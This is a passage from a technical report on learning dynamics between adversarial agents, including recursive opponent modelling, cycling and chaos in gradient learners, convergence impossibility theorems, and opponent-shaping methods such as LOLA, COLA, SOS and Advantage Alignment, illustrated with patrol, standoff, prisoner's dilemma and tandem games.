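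| Programs in the repeated standoff | What happens after the first round | Long-run average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 and order 0 | They collide about once in ten rounds | −1 each |
| Order 1 and order 0 | The order-1 program always presses, and the other holds back | +1 and −1 |
| Order 1 and order 1 | They collide about once in three rounds | −3.3 each |

These figures depend on the two programs having identical settings and histories. Random variation in their choices might make them behave differently, as it seems to have done for the order-2 agents in battle of the sexes. But two sides using the same model might be alike enough for the problem to arise. The example also shows that an agent can keep adjusting its confidence without correcting its mistake, because it never considers that the other side may be reasoning exactly as it does.

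Agents that can recognise an equal, which designs with a fixed ceiling cannot do, may do better. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that infers whether its partner is like itself and cooperates if it is. This led cooperation to emerge in their evolutionary simulations. It is less clear whether recognising an equal would support mutual restraint between adversaries, since each would have reason to appear more cooperative than it was.

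None of these experiments shows what happens when two capable language models each try to work out how deeply the other reasons. The models might settle on a pattern or keep changing depth, and theorems about convergence cover only simpler learners. A model that can find an opponent's depth also needs time to find it. GPT-5 had 40 rounds against a bot whose depth never changed, and it lost only one point for each round it lost. Two governments in a crisis might exchange only a handful of moves, and a single collision could end the game before either had learned anything about the other.

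## Learners that adapt to each other: when play settles and when it cycles

Even programs far simpler than a language model can fail to settle in the patrol game. Suppose each program stores one number, its probability of choosing the north channel. After every round, it shifts that number slightly in the direction that would have given it a higher score. This method is called gradient learning. Each program is given the other's current probability but treats it as fixed, so both are naive learners.

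### A spiral in the patrol game

Let x be the amount by which the boat's probability of guarding the north exceeds one half, and let y be the same amount for the intruder's probability of going north. The boat then earns 4xy on average, and the intruder loses as much. The boat gains by leaning the same way as the intruder, and the intruder gains by leaning away from the boat. If h is the step size, the updates are:

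x' = x + h·y

y' = y − h·x

At the equilibrium, x and y are both 0. Squaring the two lines and adding them shows whether the learners approach it. The terms in xy cancel, which leaves:

x'² + y'² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) every round. With h at 0.1, it reaches about 1.64 times its initial value after 100 rounds.

Play circles the equilibrium and drifts outwards. Suppose the boat starts by guarding the north 60 per cent of the time, while the intruder chooses each channel with equal probability. The intruder begins to favour the south, the boat follows, and the intruder turns north again. One lap takes about 63 rounds. After about 330 rounds, the intruder is certain to go south. The circles then stop widening, but play keeps cycling, with each side in turn certain or nearly certain to choose one channel. This is a slow version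 of the four-step best-response chain described earlier.

Smaller steps slow the drift without reversing it. When h is 0.01, each lap is 3 per cent wider than the last, compared with 37 per cent when h is 0.1. If the programs take turns, each responding to the other's newest probability, the laps stop widening, but play still gets no closer to equilibrium.

### Averages that settle and averages that don't

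Over a full lap, the boat spends about half its time in each channel, as it would in equilibrium. Many learning rules have this property in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The usual proof uses regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned from the best single action in hindsight. Suppose both sides' average regret shrinks to zero, which suitable rules with shrinking steps can achieve. If the boat's average leaned north, an intruder that always went south would have gained, so the actual intruder must have gained too, and the boat must have lost. But some single action would have earned the boat at least zero, so the boat would have regret, which contradicts the assumption.

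Even when average play converges, play on a given day may not settle. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that averages can converge while play itself diverges, repeats or becomes chaotic.

Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may not settle. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) traces the literature on such failures back to Lloyd Shapley in 1964. Shapley's example resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both players get 0 in a tie. The players use fictitious play, which means each best-responds to the other's whole record of past play.

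Suppose the first player is playing rock and the second is beating it with paper. Once paper becomes the most common action in the second player's record, the first player switches to scissors. The second player now loses until scissors becomes the most common action in the first player's record, and then switches to rock. The loser is always the next to switch, but each switch takes more rounds as the records get longer. Each run between switches eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so a full cycle of six runs takes about ten times as long as the previous cycle. Rock's share of a player's record swings between about 13 and 59 per cent indefinitely.

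An observer could therefore see the same pattern for a thousand rounds and wrongly conclude that play had settled. One player or the other wins each round of the cycle, so their average payoffs stay between about 0.41 and 0.59, more than the one third that each would get at the equilibrium.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found less regular behaviour in a zero-sum version. Their players learn by reinforcement, so a player's use of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average. A tie gives one player a small gain and the other an equal loss. When ties are worth zero to both, play follows regular loops around the equilibrium.

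When ties are worth 0.25, three of the five tested starting points led to chaos, and when ties are worth 0.5, four did. In the fastest case at 0.25, the gap between two nearly identical starts doubles about every 14 units of the model's time, so even an analyst who estimated the players' starting habits almost perfectly would soon be unable to forecast their play. Regular and chaotic paths also lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given start will produce.

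Sato and colleagues suggest a connection with recursive modelling. If one player's learning follows a regular cycle, an opponent that can extrapolate the cycle will exploit it. They therefore conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic, because in both cases neither player can gain by forecasting the other. They did not prove this, and the players in their own model do not forecast.

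A longer memory doesn't necessarily help learners settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* describes simulations of games with random payoffs. Learners that forgot quickly tended to converge on a single equilibrium. Those with long memories tended to cycle or become chaotic if the game was competitive, and could end up at any of several resting points if it was cooperative.

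### Why a stable average is little comfort

In Sato and colleagues' zero-sum game, players earn the equilibrium payoff on average along every path, but their payoffs at individual steps vary more than in equilibrium. The researchers note that a risk-averse player would therefore prefer the equilibrium. This variation matters far more if one bad round can start a war, because there may be no later rounds to offset the loss.

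An average can also hide the timing of the two sides' actions. In the earlier standoff example, the two order-0 programs pressed as often as equilibrium players would, but always at the same time.

Gradient learners do settle in the standoff. Suppose A starts by pressing 11 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and each round each agent shifts its probability of pressing by a hundredth of what it would gain by pressing instead of holding back. A's slightly higher rate gives B a reason to press less, which gives A a reason to press more. B stops pressing after 32 rounds, and A always presses after about 110. There are no collisions once B stops, but there is about a one in four chance of at least one before then.

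Converging to the mixed equilibrium would be no safer. At that equilibrium, both sides press at the same time in 1 per cent of rounds, so the chance of at least one collision in 100 rounds is about 63 per cent. A theorem that play converges is reassuring only if the equilibrium is acceptable and the route to it is safe.

### Optimistic updates

In zero-sum games, a small change to the learning rule can make actual play converge as well as the average. Each learner assumes that the other's latest change will repeat itself, and responds to where that would lead:

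x(t+1) = x(t) + h·[2y(t) − y(t−1)]

y(t+1) = y(t) − h·[2x(t) − x(t−1)]

Researchers call these updates optimistic, and in the patrol game the updates turn the outward spiral into an inward one. The table gives the distance from equilibrium as a multiple of the starting distance, with h set to 0.1.

| Rounds | Ordinary gradient learners | Optimistic learners |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 2.70 | 0.37 |
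| 300 | 4.45 | 0.22 |

The ordinary learner always responds to a probability that is about to change, and the forecast corrects for this delay. Forecasting is a very limited kind of opponent modelling because it extrapolates one step without modelling why the opponent's play is changing. The learners in the next section work out how their own behaviour will change the opponent's next update.

Milionis and colleagues list optimistic methods among several that provably converge in zero-sum games. The guarantee does not extend to the standoff, where optimistic updating moves play slightly faster towards the outcome in which one side always presses and the other gives way.

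### Limits on what any learning rule can guarantee

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no learning rule in a large class reaches equilibrium in every game. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They are also smooth, deterministic and continuous in time, and respond only to the current state of play. The theorem requires that play return to equilibrium at a steady rate after a small disturbance. For certain example games, no such rule converges in every nearby game, even though each nearby game has only one equilibrium. The result doesn't depend on players being rational or trying to improve their payoffs, so the obstacle is that they don't know each other's payoffs.

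In one example, three players are arranged in a ring, and each has two actions and wants to differ from the next player. In equilibrium, a player's probabilities depend on the payoffs of the neighbour trying to differ from it. If those payoffs change slightly, so does the player's equilibrium probability, but an uncoupled player cannot know this. While the other two toss coins, it must therefore stay at any probability within some range, since each would be correct for some payoffs its neighbour might have. As a result, it does not correct its own small deviations. Hart and Mas-Colell show that if none of the three corrects its deviations, there is always some direction in which play moves away from the equilibrium.

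Adversaries seldom know each other's payoffs exactly, so uncoupled rules describe them reasonably well. But both of this report's test games are exceptions to the theorem. In a zero-sum game such as the patrol game, a player can work out the other's payoffs from its own. The standoff is a potential game, in which a single formula captures every player's incentive to change its action. The formula is p + q − 10pq, where p and q are the two sides' probabilities of pressing. Real confrontations may not have such a structure.

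Uncoupled learners can always reach a weaker target, the correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the sides act as if a shared signal, like a traffic light, gave each a recommendation it has no reason to disobey. In the standoff, a signal that assigned one side to press and the other to hold back would prevent collisions. But the standoff also has a correlated equilibrium in which both sides press in one round out of 19, so reaching a correlated equilibrium does not guarantee safety.

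Players can also get round the theorem by experimenting at random. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who do this and remember two rounds can be sure of eventually reaching a pure equilibrium if one exists. In one simple rule, a player repeats its action if neither side changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it chooses its action by tossing a coin. In the standoff, two players using this rule take an average of ten rounds to settle and collide 2.5 times along the way.

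### Learners that know everyone's payoffs

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) drop the restriction on information, so their theorem covers rules that use every player's payoffs. They assume that players' mixed strategies change continuously and deterministically, and stop changing once they reach an equilibrium. They also use a demanding definition of convergence, which requires a measure of progress that always falls when play is away from equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria.

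They found a two-player game with three actions each in which no rule meets these conditions. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all possible strategies is a solid shape with no hole. A rule that met the conditions would in effect shrink the solid shape onto the loop without tearing it, which is impossible.

A loop of equilibria depends on exact numerical coincidences in the payoffs, so almost no games have one. However, Milionis and colleagues extend the result to more games by also accepting near-equilibria. In their 2022 preprint, they estimate that the problem persists even if players can still gain up to about 9 per cent of the payoff range by switching strategies. This version assumes that play stops at every near-equilibrium. Neither result covers players who randomise their updates, and Milionis and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to optimistic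 updates, which use memory.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a trivial rule converges in all games under a less demanding definition, which requires only that play end at some equilibrium from every starting point. The rule is to choose one equilibrium and head straight for it. But the players must first find that equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for doing so in games in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule is similarly hard to compute, with no fast method for calculating even its next step. They prove this for two families of rules, on standard assumptions about which problems are hard, and show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the general case.

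Computing an equilibrium is feasible for two small games with known payoffs. It might not be for two military planning systems with thousands of options each, and equilibrium would then be a poor forecast of their behaviour, even if both sides knew each other's aims.

### Beliefs with a grain of truth

The learners so far adjust their strategies by fixed rules. A more sophisticated player would hold beliefs about the opponent's whole strategy, update them by Bayes' rule and plan ahead. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players can learn to predict future play accurately and eventually behave as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Their beliefs must contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using. The result also requires that the game repeats forever,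 that players value later rounds less than earlier ones, and that each knows its own payoffs and best-responds to its beliefs.

The grain of truth can be tiny. Suppose a player initially gives its opponent's true strategy a probability of one in a thousand. If that strategy predicts every move correctly and the alternatives give each move a probability of one half, the player's probability for the true strategy rises to about 51 per cent after ten rounds and 99.9 per cent after twenty. If the initial probability were zero, it would stay at zero regardless of the opponent's moves.

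Two features of the result limit its value for deterrence. A repeated standoff has many equilibria, including lasting mutual restraint and one side's permanent dominance, and the theorem does not determine which will emerge. Players also learn to predict only what actually happens. If A never presses because it expects retaliation, its predictions may be perfect for decades even though it has never learned whether B would retaliate or is bluffing.

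It is harder to ensure that the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same type, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider, so each player may do something the other has ruled out.

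*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this problem is widespread. In many repeated games, if players' beliefs cover a diverse enough range of strategies and each player optimises, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not use. The nested agents in the previous section had a simple version of this problem, since they ruled out opponents as deep as themselves. Nachbar generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), proving that for a large class of games no beliefs can satisfy a diversity condition and also be learnable and consistent.

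*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in some very simple games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to equilibrium. The patrol game helps show why. If the boat's program predicts a 60 per cent chance that the intruder will go north, its best response is to guard the north every time. An intruder that predicted this would never go north, so the boat's forecast would be wrong. Both forecasts can be right only if each side randomises in exactly the proportions that leave the other indifferent. Each side's proportions depend on the other's payoffs, which it doesn't know.

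These results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer because they concern cases where the grain of truth is missing. Convergence does not require a literal grain of truth. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, identified exactly which beliefs lead Bayesian players to equilibrium. But an engineer would still need some reason to think that two independently built systems hold such beliefs about each other.

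### Agents that can model their equals

Leike and colleagues replied to the impossibility results by constructing a very large set of strategies that does contain its own best responses. The obstacle was self-reference. If two programs predict each other by simulation, each must simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. A program could also obtain a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite, as in the liar's paradox.

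Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. If a program is written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random. The program then produces each output half the time, much as the two sides of the patrol game do in equilibrium. The resulting set includes every strategy a computer could follow and the best responses of Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over the set. Such an agent can therefore assign positive probability to an opponent as powerful as itself.

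Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies if the agents know how their environment works. If they must learn that as well, Bayesian agents may never find the best strategy, because they avoid experiments that might do permanent damage. Leike and colleagues proved that agents get arbitrarily close to equilibrium if they all use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In a standoff, such an agent could test whether a threat is real by defying it, so a cautious Bayesian agent might be the safer opponent even though it would learn less.

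No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one with answers that improve over time, but nobody can tell when they are good enough. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach and also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

Such self-prediction is central to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025). Their agents are embedded, meaning that each treats itself as part of the world it is predicting. Each agent's hypotheses describe its own actions and the other agents' together, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. If those hypotheses include the true one (the grain of truth condition), the agents converge, to within any small margin of error, to what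 the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent is then making a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how closely its behaviour matches the others'. Meulemans and colleagues meet the grain of truth condition by again using reflective oracles and giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

This kind of equilibrium can support mutual restraint even in a single standoff. Suppose A thinks B's program will make the same choice as A's with probability s and will otherwise hold back. A then expects 1 − 11s from pressing and 0 from holding back, so it holds back if s exceeds 1/11. The threshold is the same as for B's threat in the version where B moves second, but here B has made no threat.

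Standard game theory rejects this reasoning because A's choice does not cause B's. Meulemans and colleagues defend it as rational for agents that are actually similar. But the equilibrium is subjective, meaning that each agent acts well given its own beliefs, which may be wrong about how similar the agents are. If A overestimates the similarity and B's program reasons in the standard way, B can press and take the +1 at A's expense.

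## LOLA: learning that anticipates the opponent's learning

An optimistic learner forecasts the opponent's next change but assumes it cannot influence that change. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that drops this assumption. LOLA calculates how the opponent will probably update its strategy, and how that update would differ if the agent changed its own strategy first. The agent then chooses its change partly for its effect on what the opponent learns, which makes LOLA a form of opponent shaping.

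### From the naive update to the LOLA update

Suppose each player's strategy is a single number, a for player 1 and b for player 2, and their average payoffs are V1 and V2. A naive learner moves a in the direction that raises V1, with step size δ:

a' = a + δ · ∂V1/∂a

Here ∂V1/∂a is the rate at which V1 rises as a increases while b stays the same. LOLA replaces the current b with the value that player 1 expects after player 2's next naive step, so player 1 tries to raise

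V1(a, b + Δb), where Δb = η · ∂V2/∂b

and η is player 2's step size. If the step is small, this is approximately

V1(a, b) + Δb · ∂V1/∂b

Δb depends on a, because what player 2 gains by changing b depends on what player 1 is doing. Including that dependence gives the LOLA update:

a' = a + δ · ∂V1/∂a + δη · (∂V1/∂b) · (∂²V2/∂a∂b)

The first two terms are the naive update. The last is the shaping term, and its factors have separate meanings:

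- ∂V1/∂b is how much player 1 gains when b rises. If it is zero, player 1 has no reason to influence player 2.
- ∂²V2/∂a∂b is how much a rise in a strengthens player 2's incentive to raise b. If it is zero, player 1 has no influence to use.
- δη is the product of the two step sizes. The faster player 2 learns, the more player 1 can gain by steering it.

A full derivation also produces a term for how ∂V1/∂b changes with a. Foerster and colleagues omitted it to focus on shaping, and later versions restore it. When a strategy consists of many numbers, the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the update keeps the same form.

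In the patrol game, the shaping term turns the outward spiral inwards. Let x again be the amount by which the boat's probability of guarding the north exceeds one half, and y the same for the intruder's probability of going north. If the boat leans further north, the intruder gains more by leaning south, which costs the boat. The shaping term therefore pulls the boat back towards even odds, and it does the same for the intruder:

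x' = x + h·y − h²·x

y' = y − h·x − h²·y

The squared distance from equilibrium changes by a factor of 1 − h² + h⁴ each round, which is below 1 when h is below 1. With h at 0.1, the distance falls to 0.61 times its starting value after 100 rounds. Optimistic learners do equally well, while naive learners drift out to 1.64 times their starting distance.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

LOLA became known mainly for its results in the iterated, or repeated, prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs, with A's listed first:

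| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns 1 more in any single round, whatever the other player does. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. In one, both players always defect and average −2. In another, both play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, and average −1.

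Each agent's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each round counted for 96 per cent as much as the one before.

A short calculation shows why shaping should lead towards tit-for-tat. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p after the opponent has cooperated and q after the opponent has defected. By cooperating, the opponent gives up 1 now and gains an average of 2 × 0.96 × (p − q) in the next round. The opponent therefore does better by cooperating when p − q is above about 0.52. A naive agent 1 ignores how this gap will affect the opponent's learning. The shaping term gives agent 1 a reason to widen the gap, because a wider gap makes the opponent learn to cooperate, and the opponent's cooperation is worth 2 a round to agent 1. Tit-for-tat has the widest gap possible, with p at 1 and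 q at 0.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs in this game and 50 in iterated matching pennies, which has the same payoffs as the patrol game. The agents calculated their gradients exactly in one version and estimated them from simulated play in the other.

| Pair | Tit-for-tat | Average payoff in the dilemma | Equilibrium in matching pennies | Standard deviation of payoff in matching pennies |
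|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The tit-for-tat figure for naive learners probably includes partial matches, since a player that always defects also does what tit-for-tat would do after a defection. It cannot mean that a fifth of the pairs cooperated throughout. If they had, and the rest had always defected, the average payoff would have been about −1.8. The payoffs are clearer evidence that naive pairs defected and LOLA pairs mostly cooperated.

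LOLA also worked in a harder setting, the Coin Game. Two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they could read each other's parameters, the numbers that define a strategy, and about 60 per cent when they had to infer those parameters from the opponent's moves. Rival military systems could at best infer each other's parameters.

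### Is it worth going one order higher?

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, and a third-order agent assumes that its opponent is second-order. This is level-k reasoning applied to learning rules. Foerster and colleagues tested the first few orders in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the average payoff of the agent named on the left.

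| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not run |

LOLA earned more than naive learning against every opponent, so each side had an incentive to adopt it. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, earned less than LOLA did against a naive opponent because it was overthinking. It also earned less against a LOLA opponent, even though its assumption was then correct. Foerster and colleagues took this as early evidence that LOLA would not start an arms race towards higher and higher orders. However, they had tested only gradient-based learning rules, and they expected that other methods might exploit LOLA.

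### The tandem game

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. This mistake did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple game in which it hurts both agents.

Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways. They push forwards with forces x and y, and a negative force means pedalling backwards. Moving together requires one to pedal backwards, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are

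L1 = (x + y)² − 2x

L2 = (x + y)² − 2y

Naive riders settle where x + y = 1. Rider 1's loss changes with x at a rate of 2(x + y) − 2, and rider 2's loss changes with y at the same rate. Both rates are zero when x + y = 1, so neither rider adjusts. Their losses are then 1 − 2x and 1 − 2y, which add up to zero. If they started with equal forces, each ends with a loss of 0.

Now suppose each rider looks through a naive step of size 0.1 by the other, and write s for x + y.

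1. Rider 1 expects rider 2 to change y by 0.2(1 − s), which would bring the sum to 0.8s + 0.2.
2. If rider 1 pushes one unit harder, it expects the sum to rise by only 0.8, because it expects rider 2 to ease off by 0.2.
3. Rider 1 therefore minimises (0.8s + 0.2)² − 2x. It stops adjusting when the slope, 1.6(0.8s + 0.2) − 2, is zero, which means an expected sum of 1.25.
4. The expected sum is 1.25 when the actual sum is 1.3125.

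Rider 2 makes the same calculation, so both settle at a force of 1.3125 and each loses 1.3125² − 1.3125, or about 0.41. Each then expects the other to ease off by 0.0625 in the next step, but neither does, because both are holding steady for the same reason. The forecast is wrong at every step, and nothing in the LOLA rule corrects it.

Under the small-step approximation that Letcher and colleagues used, the sum is 4/3 and each rider's loss is 4/9, which matches the average loss in their LOLA simulations. They call the behaviour arrogant because each rider accelerates to force the other to comply, without accounting for the other doing the same. A smaller step reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, and also slows learning.

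The same behaviour works very well against a naive rider. By the same arithmetic, the sum of the two forces settles at about 1.12, but the LOLA rider pushes a little harder at every step and the naive rider gives way by the same amount. Each step therefore lowers the LOLA rider's loss by about 0.05 and raises the naive rider's equally, without limit. LOLA's forecast is correct here, and it becomes harmful only when the other rider makes the same forecast.

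### Better models of the other learner

The obvious remedy is to give each agent a more accurate model of the other. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, studied what happens as the order of LOLA increases. If h(n) is a player's update at order n and α is the step size, then

h1(n + 1) = −α · the slope in x of L1(x, y + h2(n))

and the same holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. With a step of 0.1 in the tandem game, two riders of the same order settle as follows.

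| Order | What each rider assumes about the other | Sum of forces | Loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It stays where it is | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | It learns naively | 1.313 | 0.41 |
| 2 | It uses order 1 | 1.122 | 0.14 |
| 3 | It uses order 2 | 1.190 | 0.23 |
| Limit | It uses the same rule | 1.171 | 0.20 |

The sums alternate between higher and lower because a rider that expects a pushy opponent holds back, and a rider that expects a restrained opponent pushes. These swings die out if the step is small enough, which in the tandem game means below 0.375. This agrees with tests by Willi and colleagues, in which the riders' errors about each other shrank at higher orders when the step was 0.3 or less, but not when it was 0.5 or 1.

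At a step size of exactly 0.5, the swings never shrink. An order-1 rider expects the other to cancel any push completely, so it adds 1 to its force at every update, whatever the current sum. An order-2 rider expects that and reduces its force by the full current sum. An order-3 rider expects the other to retreat and adds 1 again. All higher orders continue this pattern, with odd orders pushing and even orders retreating. Levels alternated similarly in the standoff game, but there the odd ones held back. Willi and colleagues prove that at a step size of 1 the updates grow without limit, with the constant part doubling at each order.

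If the series and its slopes both converge, Willi and colleagues prove that the limit is consistent, meaning that each agent's update is the correct shaping response to the update the other actually uses. Their method, COLA (Consistent LOLA), trains two neural networks to produce the two updates directly, penalising any gap between each network's output and the correct response to the other. This avoids calculating each order of the series in turn, and it can find consistent updates even when the series diverges.

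Consistency was supposed to cure the arrogance, and Willi and colleagues prove that it does not. Their proof concerns stable fixed points, where neither player's gradient calls for a change and players taking tiny steps would not drift away after a small disturbance. In the tandem game, these are all the points where the forces sum to 1. With a step of 1, the following update for both riders is consistent:

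h = −2(x + y + 1)

When the sum is 1, this update lowers each rider's force by 4, so the riders leave every stable fixed point. The paper also proves that, for any step size, no consistent update of this straight-line form preserves more than one of these points.

The last row of the table helps explain why. At the limit, each rider correctly expects the other to yield about 0.15 for each extra unit of push. Both riders use this knowledge, and together they push too hard. False beliefs account for only about half of LOLA's loss in this game, and the other half comes from both riders trying to shape each other at once.

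Consistent updates are not unique, so two agents could follow different consistent rules. In practice, separately trained COLA networks reached similar solutions. COLA had clear advantages in other games. In a zero-sum game equivalent to the patrol game, LOLA diverges when the step size exceeds 1, while the only consistent linear update converges at any step size and does so faster as the step size grows. In the prisoner's dilemma, COLA came close to the best total payoff at a high step size by playing a noisy version of tit-for-tat. At a low step size, it defected, as did every other method tested.

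### Turning shaping down near an equilibrium

Letcher and colleagues instead limited the shaping itself. They began with LookAhead, a method from 2010 that forecasts the opponent's next step but treats the forecast as fixed. A LookAhead rider in the tandem game does not expect its own push to make the other ease off, so it settles at a sum of 1. In the patrol game, LookAhead gives exactly the same updates as the original LOLA, so forecasting alone stops the spiral there. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma, where shaping produces cooperation.

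Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) mixes the two by multiplying the shaping term by a number p between 0, which gives LookAhead, and 1, which gives LOLA. At each step, it reduces p if the shaping term would otherwise turn the update against LookAhead's direction. It also reduces p towards zero as the players' gradients become small, which happens near a fixed point. Shaping can therefore influence which equilibrium the players approach, but it fades before it can push them past it.

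Letcher and colleagues prove the following for sufficiently small steps:

- Players who start close enough to a stable fixed point converge to it.
- If SOS converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the game, which LOLA may not.
- From a random start, SOS almost never converges to a strict saddle, a fixed point from which some small disturbance would carry the players away.

In experiments, SOS matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and brought average losses in the tandem game back to 0. The tandem result is supported more by the experiments than by the first guarantee, because the guarantee's proof assumes that each stable fixed point is isolated, and the tandem game has a line of them.

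The first guarantee also covers only players who start nearby. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) proves that any reasonable algorithm can cycle or diverge in some games, even in simple two-player markets, so none can extend the guarantee to every game and every starting point.

### Shaping without imagined updates

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists three practical limits of LOLA: it assumes knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, it relies on second derivatives that are noisy to estimate, and it considers only the opponent's next update. LOLA's results can also depend on how the programmer encodes a strategy as numbers. The method in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reduces this problem.

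Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape opponents without simulating their updates. They assume that the opponent seeks its own reward and is more likely to choose actions that it expects to pay well. Their method uses advantages. An action's advantage is how much more a player expects to earn from it than from its usual play in the same situation. The agent learns from an adjusted advantage:

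A* = A1(now) + βγ · [discounted sum of A1 in past rounds] · A2(now)

A1 is the agent's own advantage and A2 is the opponent's. β reflects how strongly the opponent favours higher-reward actions, and γ is the discount factor for later rounds. The second term favours actions that help the opponent if the agent has done well in the interaction so far, and actions that hurt the opponent if the agent has done badly.

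For example, suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1 for the opponent. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 0.8, so the agent becomes more likely to take the action. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −2.8, and the agent becomes less likely to take it. This is close to tit-for-tat, and agents trained this way learned a very similar strategy in the prisoner's dilemma.

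Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on how the strategies are encoded, LOLA's shaping term can take a similar form, as a product of the two players' advantages. They also prove that their own shaping term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push players away from one, whereas LOLA does in the tandem game. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so their term does not push players out of that either.

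Advantage Alignment works in larger settings than LOLA's original tests. In Commons Harvest, agents see only part of an orchard, and apples stop growing back where the agents have eaten them all. Five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent shared the orchard with two agents that overharvested. The copies scored 1.63 each, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1. The best competing method scored 0.94. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of an earlier contest and reported the best of ten trained agents, so a typical one may do worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the method to many players by summing the product over all the other players.

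Advantage Alignment still needs an estimate of what the opponent gains. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, removed that requirement once training is over. They trained a neural network, DUOS, to act as the learning rule. After each match, it adjusts the agent's strategy using only the agent's own payoffs and observations, including the opponent's moves. They trained it first against naive learners, copies of itself and opponents with fixed strategies, then through six rounds against opponents trained to exploit it. In a tournament covering five games, DUOS ranked first on average score and on its score against itself.

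The second of those rankings needs some caution because, when DUOS trained against itself, Lee and colleagues gave both copies the average of their two payoffs. Training therefore directly rewarded the rule for raising its copy's payoff, an incentive that a real adversary would not share.

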